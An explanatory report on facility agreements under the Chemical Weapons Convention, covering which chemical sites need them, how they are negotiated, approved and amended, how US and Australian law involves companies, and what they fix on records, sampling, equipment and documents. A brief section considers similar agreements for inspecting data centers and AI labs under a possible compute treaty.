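# Facility agreements under the Chemical Weapons Convention and their possible use at data centers and AI labs

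## What a facility agreement is and which chemical plants need one

A facility agreement is a standing agreement between a state and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that oversees the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Each agreement covers one site and sets out in advance how OPCW inspectors will work there, including which areas, records, samples and equipment they may expect on every visit. The company that runs the site is not a party. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Facility agreements* (2015), defines the document as a site-specific agreement between the US government and the OPCW.

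Inspectors have little time at most of the working chemical plants they visit. A routine inspection may last up to 96 hours at a site in the middle tier of risk and 24 hours at the lower tiers, unless the state agrees to more. Only sites that make warfare agents or their immediate precursors have no time limit. The team is usually two to four people. The UK government warns firms in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors arrive with "little, if any, knowledge" of the site and its processes, because governments do not declare that information to the OPCW. Plant staff first give a briefing of up to three hours, which does not count against the limit. After that, any argument over a locked door, a production file or an instrument that the safety officer does not want near a reactor uses up inspection time.

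The general rules of inspection leave room for such arguments. Inspectors may examine the records they consider relevant and choose the items to inspect. But they may request only the information necessary for the inspection, and the state may object to questions to staff that it considers irrelevant. Both sides can follow these rules in good faith and still disagree about whether inspectors may see a particular record. A facility agreement replaces "relevant" and "necessary" with a list for that plant, as far as its contents can be foreseen.

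### The Convention and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The OPCW's edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A drum of the same chemical can therefore be lawful feedstock in one warehouse and part of a weapon in another. Counting drums isn't enough to tell which, so OPCW inspectors go into ordinary factories and compare what happens there with what the government has reported.

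The OPCW has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a vote, meets once a year and adopts the model agreements that serve as templates for facility agreements. The Executive Council approves each facility agreement. It has 41 member states, which the Conference elects for two years under a regional quota. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director-General, negotiates the agreements, and its inspectors have to work under them.

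On the other side of the table sits the National Authority, the government office through which each member deals with the OPCW and with its own companies. In Britain it belongs to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose officials escort the inspectors from the airport onwards. The state that receives the inspectors is the Inspected State Party, or the host state for short. (The treaty reserves the capitalised term "Host State" for a rarer case, a country with another state's facility on its soil.)

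### Three schedules and a yearly declaration

How closely the OPCW looks at a site depends on which of three lists, called schedules, its chemicals are on. The schedules are based on how dangerous a chemical is, weighed against its ordinary commercial use.

Schedule 1 contains sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin and other agents, along with precursors one step away from them. These chemicals have little or no peaceful use, though laboratories use one of them, the toxin saxitoxin, in medical diagnosis, and the Convention has a special rule for shipments of 5 milligrams or less. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons but which industry may make in bulk.

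The Convention also covers a residual class, the "other chemical production facilities", which make large amounts of organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. They are covered because of what their equipment could make.

Inspections follow annual declarations, in which each government reports what its sites did in the past year and what they plan to do in the next. For example, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026 on 20 August 2025. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that had declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, and 37 that had declared activities at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant sites. These figures count states, each of which may have many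 sites.

By the end of March 2026, 90 states with something to declare had filed their declarations for 2024, 21 of them after the deadline. Late filing weakens anything that relies on declarations, including facility agreements, because the Secretariat can prepare an agreement only for a site that a government has declared.

### Plant, plant site, facility

The Convention defines "unit", "plant" and "plant site" so that each is contained in the next. A unit is the set of vessels and other equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained building or area with one or more units, along with supporting infrastructure such as its own small stores, control laboratory and records. A plant site is one or more plants at one location under one operational control, together with shared offices, repair shops, warehouses, research laboratories and waste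 treatment. Where the treaty deals with peaceful industry, "facility" can mean any of the three.

The distinction between a plant and a plant site affects which rules inspectors rely on. A Schedule 2 agreement covers the plant site, but the inspection focuses on the declared plant within it. A request to see the reactor in the declared plant is expected. If inspectors want to see a research laboratory elsewhere on the site, the same agreement applies, but they have to rely on different rules.

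Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site (the "Verification Annex") defines a facility agreement as an "agreement or arrangement" between a member state and the OPCW "relating to a specific facility subject to on-site verification". Because the facility must be "specific", a single agreement can't cover a country's whole chemical industry. The definition also excludes every site that is not subject to routine inspection. There are many such sites, because a site can be large enough that it must be declared but too small for routine inspection.

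The definition does not specify what a facility agreement must contain. The Conference adopted templates for this, including the OPCW's *Model for Facility Agreements for Schedule 1 Facilities* and *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998). Under the Schedule 2 template, an agreement is meant to make the Convention easier to carry out at that site, and the Convention prevails wherever the two conflict. A host state therefore cannot use a facility agreement to negotiate away an inspection right granted by the treaty.

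### Which sites need an agreement

Whether a site needs an agreement depends mostly on its schedule.

| Kind of site | Facility agreement | Rule in the Verification Annex | Limit on a routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facility | Compulsory | Part III, paragraph 3 | None |
| Laboratory making less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year, not for protective purposes | None: no declaration and no inspection | Part VI, paragraph 12 | Not applicable |
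| Schedule 2 plant site above the inspection threshold | The default, unless the host state and the Secretariat agree that it is not needed | Part VII, paragraphs 17 and 24 | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 plant site | Only if the host state requests one | Part VIII, paragraph 19 | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production facility | Only if the host state requests one | Part IX, paragraph 16 | 24 hours |

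Paragraph 3 of Part III in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires a facility agreement for each declared site where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons, and for former weapons factories. These sites pose a different problem from peaceful industry because their operators have no customers or competitors to worry about.

**Schedule 1.** A member state may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the Convention allows a few kinds of producer. The main one is the "single small-scale facility", of which a state may have one. Only the national ceiling limits its output, but the Convention also limits its equipment. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all vessels larger than 5 litres may together hold no more than 500 litres, and production lines may not be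 set up for continuous operation. Presumably these limits are meant to prevent the site from quickly producing a military stockpile.

Besides its single small-scale facility, a state may run one other facility that makes up to 10 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for protective purposes. It may also approve facilities that each make more than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year is exempt from declaration and verification, provided its work is not for protective purposes.

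At the single small-scale facility, inspectors check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and that the total stays within 1 tonne. At the other sites, they check that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the amounts fit the declared need, and that nobody diverts the product. A facility agreement has to let inspectors make these checks.

**Schedule 2.** Here a site needs an agreement only if it is big enough for inspection. The threshold depends on the chemical:

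- 10 kg a year of BZ, an incapacitating agent that the schedule marks with an asterisk;
- 1 tonne a year of the other toxic chemicals in part A of the schedule, amiton and PFIB;
- 10 tonnes a year of the precursors in part B.

A whole plant site is subject to inspection if even one of its plants produced, processed or consumed more than the inspection threshold in any of the previous three calendar years, or is expected to do so in the next. For each chemical, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold.

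If a factory consumes 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, its government must declare it, because the declaration threshold for a part B chemical is 1 tonne. The factory is not subject to routine inspection, however, so it has no need for a facility agreement. If it consumes 12 tonnes in one year, it becomes liable to inspection and stays liable for the next three years, even if consumption falls back to 4 tonnes the next year.

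Such a site normally gets a facility agreement unless the host state and the Secretariat both agree that it doesn't need one. If they agree to go without one, requests to see the rest of the site fall under managed access, a set of rules that lets a host protect sensitive things while still answering inspectors' questions.

**Schedule 3 and the rest.** The starting point flips. There is no agreement unless the host state wants one, and the Secretariat cannot insist.

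The Convention does not explain this gradation, but the reason may be how often sites are inspected. According to the UK government, British Schedule 1 sites have been inspected every two to three years on average and Schedule 2 sites every three to four, while it could not give a frequency for the lower tiers. The treaty caps a state's yearly inspections in those lower tiers at three plus 5 per cent of the number of Schedule 3 and other sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would therefore get at most eight inspections a year, and the average site would wait more than twelve years for one. With 1,000 sites, the wait would be at least fifty years. Negotiating an agreement for such a rare 24-hour visit would hardly be worth the time, although a host with an unusually sensitive plant can still ask for one.

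If this is right, a facility agreement is most useful where the same inspectorate keeps returning to the same site with the same questions. The case for one is less clear at Schedule 2 sites, where three or four years pass between visits. That may be why the treaty makes an agreement the default there but lets the two sides drop it.

### The interest for AI treaties

People who study possible treaties on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. If states agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, inspectors would have to enter privately owned sites that run day and night and hold many trade secrets. Most of the work there would be lawful, but the same equipment could also do forbidden work. The Chemical Weapons Convention was written for sites like these, and its facility agreements let the parties negotiate the terms of a visit beforehand. Nobody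 appears to have concluded such an agreement for a data center or an AI lab.

A facility agreement for a data center would cover things unfamiliar to a chemical inspector. An accelerator chip is a processor built for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI systems. A rack is the metal frame that holds a data center's servers, which contain the chips, along with their power and network connections. A log is a record that software writes as it runs, typically with the time, the job and the user or machine involved. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

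## How an agreement is drafted, approved and changed

The process of making a facility agreement starts when a government declares the site. OPCW inspectors then carry out an initial inspection, in which they check the declaration and start drafting the agreement with the host state's officials. The two sides settle the final text, the Executive Council approves it, and a representative of each side signs. The Convention allows about half a year for this process at a Schedule 1 facility, but in the first years it took much longer.

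### From the declaration to a draft

Part III of the Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires an initial inspection "promptly" after a state declares a Schedule 1 facility. The parties must complete the facility agreement within 180 days of the first declaration or, for a state that has just joined, of the Convention's entry into force there. The host state gets at least 72 hours' notice of the initial inspection, compared with 24 hours for later ones. During the initial inspection, the inspectors work on the agreement and plan future checks, including any monitoring instruments they may want to leave on site.

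At a Schedule 2 plant site, the parties must conclude the agreement within 90 days of the end of the initial inspection. The OPCW has up to a year after the first declaration to carry out that inspection, so a new site can go about fifteen months without an agreement before anyone misses a deadline. For sites already running when the Convention entered into force, the OPCW was to carry out the initial inspection "preferably" within three years. A delay in sending inspectors leaves the parties less time to conclude a Schedule 1 agreement, but it does not shorten the 90 days for a Schedule 2 agreement, which start only when the inspection ends.

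The inspectors have another task during the initial inspection of a Schedule 2 site. They assess how much risk the site poses to the aims of the Convention, and so how often and how closely the OPCW should inspect it. Part VII, paragraph 18, gives them five criteria:

- how toxic the scheduled chemicals are, and any end-products made with them;
- how much of the scheduled chemicals the site typically stores;
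- how much feedstock for those chemicals it typically stores;
- the production capacity of the Schedule 2 plants;
- how readily the site could start to produce, store and fill toxic chemicals.

The Convention does not specify how to weigh the five criteria against one another, and none of them concerns the intentions of the government or the company. Inspectors may also consider other factors. A company can supply most of the facts about toxicity, stocks and capacity from its files, but inspectors must rely more on judgement to assess whether a site could switch to making weapons. Suppose two sites each consume 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, one on a fixed production line and the other in general-purpose reactors that its staff re-pipe every few weeks. Even if their stocks were identical, the second site could probably change products faster, so inspectors would have reason to rate it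 as the higher risk.

The agreement must then state the frequency and intensity of inspections. It does not give dates, because the Secretariat must choose sites in a way that keeps the exact timing of inspections unpredictable. No Schedule 2 site may receive more than two of these inspections in a calendar year. For Schedule 1 facilities, the OPCW makes a similar assessment based on the quantities produced, the facility's characteristics and the work done there, but there is no fixed yearly maximum.

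Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the rules of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in force in April 2026, the inspectors and the US host team negotiate the draft agreement during the inspection. The opening briefing may already cover a draft, so the inspectors need not start from a blank template. After the inspection, the Bureau writes to the company about issues that need follow-up and tells it the status of the draft.

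### Approval, signature and entry into force

The office that negotiates the final text varies by country. In India it is the National Authority, according to the legal database Indian Kanoon. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006) name the State Department as the National Authority, but the Bureau also helps negotiate every final agreement for the sites it regulates and must approve each one.

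The agreement then goes to the Executive Council. Under the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) and its Schedule 2 counterpart, it enters into force once the Council has approved it and both parties have signed. If the host state needs a further domestic step, such as a vote in parliament, it must tell the OPCW so in writing by the date of signature. The agreement then enters into force when the state reports that it has completed that step. The models set no time limit for doing so.

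One likely reason for requiring 41 states to approve the inspection arrangements for a single laboratory is to stop a government from negotiating softer terms than other states have, though the Convention does not give a reason. Common templates also help prevent this. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, considered greater uniformity among agreements the main advantage of templates.

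The *Facility Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Organisation* (1998), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, shows how the signing works. It covers a Schedule 1 facility for protective purposes at the Prins Maurits Laboratory in Rijswijk, which TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran. The Dutch ambassador to the OPCW and the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, signed the agreement on 12 October 1998, and TNO did not sign. To enter into force, it still needed the Council's approval and an exchange of written notifications that each side had met its internal requirements.

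### The late start in 1997 and 1998

For the Convention's original members, the first 180-day limit ended on 26 October 1997. Part III also requires the parties to base their agreements on models approved by the Conference, but the Conference adopted the models for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 only on 20 November 1998, almost thirteen months later. States therefore had to complete agreements before there was an approved model to base them on. The 90-day limit for Schedule 2 sites also ended before the model existed if inspectors finished the initial inspection before 22 August 1998.

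Diplomats were working on templates before the OPCW existed. A negotiating text from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that wrote the Convention, already contained models for Schedule 2 facilities and for single small-scale facilities. The Schedule 2 model ran to about four pages, judging by the table of contents. The 1998 version is far longer. By page 15 it is only at the third of its eleven attachments, and three of the earlier pages are health and safety forms.

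The body that prepared for the OPCW's opening left the model agreements unfinished. In May 1997 the Conference referred them to its Committee of the Whole, which was open to all members, and that December the Conference decided how to deal with the remaining questions. Facilitators then worked on the texts with the interested states. The Council approved the Schedule 2 draft on 4 September 1998 and the Schedule 1 draft on 9 October. The OPCW (1998) described the Schedule 2 model as part of the September session's major achievement, along with an agreement on who pays for verification at weapons sites. Before the Conference voted, the OPCW Director-General still asked member states to consider problems with two provisions, including one on the meeting where inspectors present their preliminary findings. The model for former weapons factories, the OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical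 Weapons Production Facilities* (1999), did not come until 29 June 1999.

Inspections went ahead in the meantime. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) records 125 completed routine inspections in 22 member states by the end of 1997. Without an agreement, inspectors had to rely on the Convention's general rules. The Council also approved two Schedule 1 facility agreements that year, although no model had been adopted. For chemical weapons destruction plants, it approved five transitional verification arrangements, a stopgap the Convention allows when such a plant is already running or about to start.

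Two Schedule 1 agreements were far fewer than needed, since 16 states had declared planned activities with Schedule 1 chemicals by the end of 1997, which suggests that at least 16 facilities needed one. The lack of model agreements doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Only 31 of the 87 original members submitted their initial declarations within the required 30 days, which delayed agreements for the facilities that the others had yet to declare. Inspectors were also busy with chemical weapons and the sites that made, stored or destroyed them. This work took up 92 per cent of the 7,565 inspector-days that the OPCW recorded in 1997, leaving 594 for peaceful facilities.

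The Dutch agreement gives some idea of how long a single case could take. The Netherlands was a member from the beginning, and the two sides signed 531 days after the Convention entered into force, although the limit was 180 days. They signed three days after the Council approved the draft Schedule 1 model and more than five weeks before the Conference adopted it. The agreement follows the model closely, so the negotiators were presumably working from the draft. One difference is that the adopted model has a line for inspection frequency, which the Dutch planning data do not include.

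Congress passed the law on inspections of American industry on 21 October 1998, but the Department of Commerce did not issue its first rules for companies until 30 December 1999, more than a year after the Conference had adopted the model agreements.

Part III sets no consequence for missing the deadline, such as closing the facility or suspending inspections, so meeting it depends on the willingness of both sides. US rules are stricter for new Schedule 1 production. The government must conclude the agreement before the facility begins producing more than 100 g, which gives the company a reason to want the talks finished.

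### Changing an agreement

The model agreements make some parts of an agreement easier to change than others, because a plant's working hours change more often than its legal obligations.

| What changes | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The main sections, including the maximum team size and the language of the inspection | Both parties, with the Executive Council's approval | After approval and signature, or once the host state has completed any domestic step |
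| Most attachments, including the list of records | Authorised representatives of both parties; the Director-General informs the Council | After four weeks, unless either party revokes its consent |
| Working hours, holidays, and equipment that the host has volunteered to lend | The host state alone | The models set no waiting period |
| Inspection frequency and estimates of inspection length, team size and equipment weight | The OPCW alone | The models set no waiting period |

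Suppose a company replaces its paper batch records with a database. Representatives of the host state and the OPCW can rewrite the list of records without asking the Council, and the new list takes effect four weeks later. Until then, either the host state or OPCW headquarters can undo what its representative agreed to. If the company moves to a night shift, the host state only has to send in the new hours.

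The attachments contain most of the facts about the particular plant, while the main sections come almost word for word from the model agreement. Only changes to the main sections go back to the Council, so it doesn't have to debate details such as public holidays. This also makes it harder for two governments to end up with different general terms of inspection.

Some subjects appear in more than one part of an agreement. The Dutch agreement limits the inspection team to four people in its main text and repeats that number in the planning data that the OPCW may update. The OPCW could plan for three inspectors on its own authority, but it would need a formal amendment to send five, because the main text would still limit the team to four.

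The Convention requires a Schedule 2 agreement to specify the frequency of inspections, but the OPCW can change it by itself when necessary for the effective conduct of inspections. A government that signs an agreement with one inspection every three years therefore can't hold the OPCW to that number, although the Convention limits inspections to two a year.

The host state has a similar power over working hours. The Dutch laboratory's hours were 9:00 to 16:00 on weekdays, and outside them it could not support access to its area for highly toxic chemicals. An inspection was planned to last 72 hours. If it ran continuously from a Monday morning, only 21 of those hours would fall within working time. A government could cut this to 15, without anyone's approval, by shortening the working day to five hours. The models let the host update its hours only "as necessary for the effective conduct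 of inspections", so the OPCW would have grounds to object, but it would be doing so after the change, under the Convention's ordinary procedure for disputes.

Part III also requires the models to take account of future technological developments, but neither model has a section on the subject. The parties would probably have to rely on the rule that lets representatives modify attachments, which should work for a new instrument or a new kind of record. If new technology required a change to the main text, the parties would have to go back to the Council, and if the problem affected every site, they would presumably want the Conference to revise the model too.

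### How an agreement ends

An agreement has no fixed term, and the model agreements contain no clause that lets either party leave by giving notice. A Schedule 2 agreement lasts as long as the site is subject to inspection. If the thiodiglycol factory's consumption falls back from 12 tonnes to 4, its agreement lasts three more years, unless the host state and the OPCW choose to keep it. Keeping it would make sense for a plant whose output moves above and below the threshold, since the parties would not have to renegotiate each time.

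At a Schedule 1 facility, the Executive Council decides when the inspection rules no longer apply, so a government can't end the agreement just by announcing that it has closed its laboratory. The Convention doesn't explain why Schedule 1 facilities are treated differently, but other states presumably want to see for themselves that work has stopped at a site that has made nerve agents.

### Where the company stands

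The company's staff give the safety briefing, fetch the records and have inspectors in their control room. But the company is not a party to the agreement, so any rights or duties it has under it must come through national law.

American law gives the company a part in the negotiations. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title requires the National Authority to notify the owner or operator before work on an agreement begins. The company may join the government's preparations and, as far as practicable under the Convention, observe the talks with the OPCW. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will generally consult the company, which may comment before the agreement is final. The Bureau must consider the comments but does not have to follow them.

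US law gives the owner or operator of a Schedule 2 site the host state's part in deciding whether the site can go without an agreement. At Schedule 3 and other chemical production sites, the US team will seek an agreement only if the company requests one, and the government must then ensure that the parties conclude it.

Congress also required an agreement to identify the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may examine, and those they may not. The OPCW's models have no separate attachment for things that are off limits. A list of exclusions might reassure a company, but it can't override the Convention. US companies could see the general form of an agreement in advance in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement*, which names the two parties and leaves blanks for the facility.

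A facility agreement narrows what people can argue about once the inspectors are inside, but an American company may still refuse to let them in without a warrant. Under the statute, the agreement may not limit in any way the owner's right to withhold consent. If the company has not consented within four hours of the Bureau's notice, the Bureau seeks an administrative warrant. These rules presumably exist because the Constitution protects against unreasonable searches. Consent covers access to any area, item or record necessary for the inspection, except information under US arms export controls. The leader of the host team judges whether a particular request is reasonable.

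Australia relies more on permits. The *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, in its 2014 version, requires the responsible minister to conclude agreements for facilities that expect to produce more than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year. The minister may also conclude agreements for other sites, including Schedule 2 sites. Section 76 lets an agreement cover whatever the minister thinks necessary to give effect to the Convention. Unlike the American statute, the Act does not give the operator a right to take part in the preparations or observe the negotiations.

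The minister can still hold the operator to the facility agreement by making compliance a condition of its permit. An operator needs a permit if its plant handles scheduled chemicals above certain amounts. Breaking a condition is an offence with a maximum penalty of 100 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law sets fines. A prosecutor does not have to prove intent, although the operator can plead a reasonable excuse. The minister may also revoke the permit, which is likely to worry a company more than the fine. Producing Schedule 1 chemicals without a permit carries up to five years in prison.

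Australian law also uses the agreement to limit what inspectors can do. After the opening briefing, the inspection team must give the director of Australia's Chemical Weapons Convention Office a plan of what it wants to do and where. Under section 74, both the plan and the inspection must be consistent with the facility agreement. If there is no agreement, section 75 requires the team to adjust its plan under the rules of managed access. As in the United States, inspectors enter with the operator's consent or with a warrant.

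The American approach seems better at getting the details right, because the people who know the plant can correct a draft before the government signs it. But the Australian permit gives the company a stronger reason to cooperate afterwards. Nothing in the Convention prevents a state from combining the two approaches. An Australian operator can ask a tribunal to review a permit condition it objects to, but the review wouldn't change the facility agreement, which only Australia and the OPCW can amend.

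## What the agreement fixes at the plant

The OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 2 plant sites has 15 sections and 11 attachments. The sections barely vary from site to site, while the attachments are filled in for each site. Some require specific facts, but Attachment 9, on records, is only a heading above an empty page. The model sets no minimum level of detail for the attachments, so agreements at two plants can differ greatly in how much they settle in advance. If Attachment 9 lists only "production records", inspectors and hosts will have almost the same argument during an inspection as they would without it.

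### Which text prevails

Section 1 gives the Convention precedence over the agreement, and Section 11 gives the main sections precedence over the attachments. The attachments still bind both parties except where they conflict with the main text. Two authorised representatives can change most attachments without asking the Executive Council, so without this order they could undo terms that the Council had approved.

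The order of precedence also makes the lists in the attachments a minimum that inspectors can count on. The clause on sampling applies "without prejudice to" the Convention's own sampling rules, and the clause on equipment has a similar reservation. If Attachment 10 names two sampling points and the inspectors want a sample from a third, the attachment doesn't entitle them to it, but they can still ask for it under the Convention. Attachment 9 similarly covers the records that the host shows "routinely", so a host that leaves a document off the list can still argue about showing it but gains no right to refuse.

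### Team, timetable and conversations

The main text fixes the maximum team size and one or more working languages, which must be languages of the Convention. Attachment 11 fixes the number of sub-teams the site must accommodate, each with at least two inspectors. A team of four can therefore work in at most two places at once, and the host knows it needs escorts for two groups. Attachment 1 gives the planning figures, including working hours and the estimated length of an inspection. The estimate does not change the Convention's 96-hour limit.

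The inspection period starts as soon as the opening briefing ends, unless the parties agree otherwise. If the inspectors ask for a site tour, the host may give them one lasting up to two hours. During the inspection, the team leader must announce each step early enough for the host to arrange access without unnecessary delay. The host also provides a room that the inspectors can lock and seal.

If the host asks, inspectors may speak to plant staff only through the host's representative or with the representative present. This protects the company from employees giving away trade secrets in conversation, but an employee who wanted to report something illegal would also have to do so in front of a government official.

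The model has no attachment on interviews or photographs. An older American template, the *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), adds one for each, for a total of 13. The US government has since dropped the template from its rules, and the Bureau's *15 CFR Part 716* marks its old place as "reserved". But the template still shows how one government wanted to complete the OPCW's form.

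Under the American template, the host must make a staff member available within 24 hours of a formal request for an interview. The host may require a lawyer to be present and limit the questions to the purpose of the inspection. The longest normal inspection lasts four days, so inspectors who request an interview on the last day may have to leave before it takes place.

Staff of the host or the plant take photographs at the inspectors' request, using an instant camera. They take identical pictures in sequence so that each side can keep one. The host may check that a picture shows only what the inspectors asked for, and the inspectors may ask for another if it doesn't show enough. If either side finds a picture unsatisfactory, the host destroys it in front of the inspectors.

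At the end of the inspection, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing, early enough for the host to prepare comments before the debriefing closes. The model agreement requires them to attach the host's written comments to the findings. If the two sides can't settle a disagreement at the plant, OPCW headquarters can therefore receive both accounts of it.

### Areas and records

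Attachment 8 has one part for the areas that inspectors may enter and another for what they may do there. Negotiators can draw the list of areas from Part VII of the Verification Annex, which names eight kinds that an inspection may include. These cover the chemical's path through the plant, from the delivery of raw materials to the treatment of waste.

National rules can add to the treaty's list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also includes associated laboratories and first aid or medical sections among the places inspectors may need to see. It doesn't explain why, but medical supplies might show which chemicals the staff expect to be exposed to.

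The Convention gives inspectors access to records to provide assurance that nobody has diverted the declared chemical and that production matches the declarations. A record is useful for this if it helps inspectors trace a quantity of the chemical from one place to another. Much of what a company most wants to protect, such as its recipes and prices, helps little with that.

American companies must show inspectors a wide range of records whether or not an agreement lists them. The Bureau requires the documents behind their declarations and all records of the movement of declared chemicals, their feedstocks and their products into, around and out of the site. The documents behind the declarations must include records of activities since the start of the previous calendar year, so an inspection in November 2026 would require records from January 2025 onwards. At an American plant, Attachment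 9 therefore mainly settles the format of the records and what staff may cover up. The list itself would be more important in a country with weaker rules.

### Samples

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They don't need to know the composition of a product made of unscheduled chemicals for this, and a company may have spent years developing that product.

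Attachment 10 covers the sampling points, the methods for taking, handling and splitting samples, the analysis, and who pays to dispose of the waste. Negotiators should choose the points "with due consideration to" those that the operators already use. Existing points are safer, since staff have already worked out how to draw liquid from them without opening a line under pressure. But using them also means the company knows where inspectors will normally look, which is a good reason to preserve the inspectors' right to ask for a sample elsewhere.

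The Bureau of Export Administration's template sets out the procedure in more detail. Plant or government staff normally take the sample with the site's own equipment while the inspectors watch. If the inspectors ask, staff then split it into at least four parts:

- one for analysis at the site;
- one that the inspectors may keep under their control for later reference or for analysis at a laboratory chosen by the OPCW;
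- one for the host state;
- one for the company.

The sample is presumably split so that nobody has to accept a result from someone else's test. If the OPCW's laboratory reports a nerve agent, the company can test its own part. The inspectors must destroy theirs within 60 days, which should reassure a company that doesn't want its product kept abroad. But if a question comes up three months later, only the host and the company might still have any of the sample.

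The inspectors have a right to analyse samples on site with their own approved equipment, and they may ask for a repeat if a result is ambiguous. The host can stop the analysis if it departs from the agreed method or threatens safety. If the two sides can't agree to continue, the inspectors record this in their preliminary findings. A host that can't agree to a sample must explain why in writing, with supporting documents, and try to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

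### Equipment restrictions and their substitutes

Inspectors bring instruments from an OPCW-approved list, and a chemical plant may have good reasons to keep some of them out. For example, an ordinary camera could ignite flammable vapour, and a laptop could copy files unrelated to the inspection. A table in Part A of Attachment 5 lists each item, any restriction on its use, the reason for the restriction, and an alternative way to meet the inspection requirement if the inspectors need one.

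In the fourth column of the table, a host that writes "no cameras in the reactor hall" is also expected to say how inspectors can get a picture of the reactor. If the host has no alternative, the OPCW's negotiators will see that before they agree to the restriction. The plant's engineers can also test an alternative during the negotiations, without using up inspection time.

The host has to provide the alternative only "if so required by the inspection team", and the model contains no test of whether an alternative is good enough. A photograph taken by a plant employee from ten metres away would fill the table's fourth column, even if it were too blurred to show a gauge reading.

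Section 2 of the model has a similar rule for safety. When a host refuses an inspection activity, it "may explain" the safety considerations, but it "shall provide" another means of carrying out the activity. Requiring the substitute rather than the explanation seems right, since inspectors can do more with another source of information than with a reason for the refusal. Part E of Attachment 2 lets the parties agree in advance on substitutes for known dangers. The rest of that attachment covers matters such as exposure limits, protective clothing, medical screening and emergency evacuation.

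If a host restricted an instrument to protect a trade secret, the safety rule would not help inspectors, but the equipment table would, because it lists confidentiality as a possible reason for a restriction and has the same column for alternatives.

Part B of Attachment 5 lists equipment that the host has volunteered to lend. Inspectors may check its performance before they use it, since a faulty balance, for example, could hide a missing quantity. Part C covers decontamination. Under the American template, the host can require inspectors to leave their protective gear behind if contamination is confirmed or hazardous waste rules apply, but it must reimburse the OPCW. The inspectors may destroy the gear themselves or watch its destruction.

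### Documents that stay at the site

Attachment 3 covers confidential areas, receipts for documents, storage and the removal of information from the site. It also provides for a dual control container, which the host and the OPCW seal jointly so that neither can open it without the other noticing. The container and the documents in it stay at the plant between inspections, so the next team can compare a new document with the one the previous team saw, even though the OPCW never took a copy away.

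The Bureau of Export Administration's template divides documents into three classes. Inspectors may take some away, use others freely at the site, and read the rest only under direct supervision. The host marks and numbers each document, and a representative of the plant acknowledges its release in writing before the inspectors see it. The inspectors return supervised documents immediately after reading them, and any others that must stay at the site when the inspection ends. They can ask to have these documents put in the container instead.

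The container's inventory lists the type of data, the medium, the volume and the reason for the restriction. The team leader, or an inspector the leader chooses, can use the contents from the start of the opening briefing to the end of the debriefing. Only records attached to the preliminary findings may leave the premises. Before releasing a document or photograph, the host removes anything irrelevant to the inspection.

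These rules give the host considerable power because it decides which class a document belongs to and what is irrelevant. An inspector who reads a supervised document can describe it in the findings but can't show colleagues the original. If a question comes up at headquarters, the OPCW would have to send someone to the plant to answer it.

The model agreement also calls for a procedure to give the host copies of inspectors' notebooks. The host can then check that inspectors aren't taking trade secrets away in their notes. But the copies may also show the host which of its answers the inspectors didn't believe.

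### Schedule 1: the whole facility

The OPCW's model for Schedule 1 facilities shares most of its wording with the Schedule 2 model. It adds a section on visits for servicing monitoring systems and omits the attachment listing open areas, which is not needed.

| Subject | Schedule 2 plant site | Schedule 1 facility |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | The declared plant first, other areas on request | The whole declared facility |
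| What the parties write about areas | A list of areas and the scope of the work in each | A description of the facility, with procedures for unimpeded access |
| Site tour | Up to two hours | No time limit in the model |
| Instruments left between inspections | No provision | A list, with installation points, maintenance and protection against tampering |
| Service visits | No provision | Limited to the monitoring systems |
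| Inventory markers | No provision | Only at the single small-scale facility, and only during the inspection |

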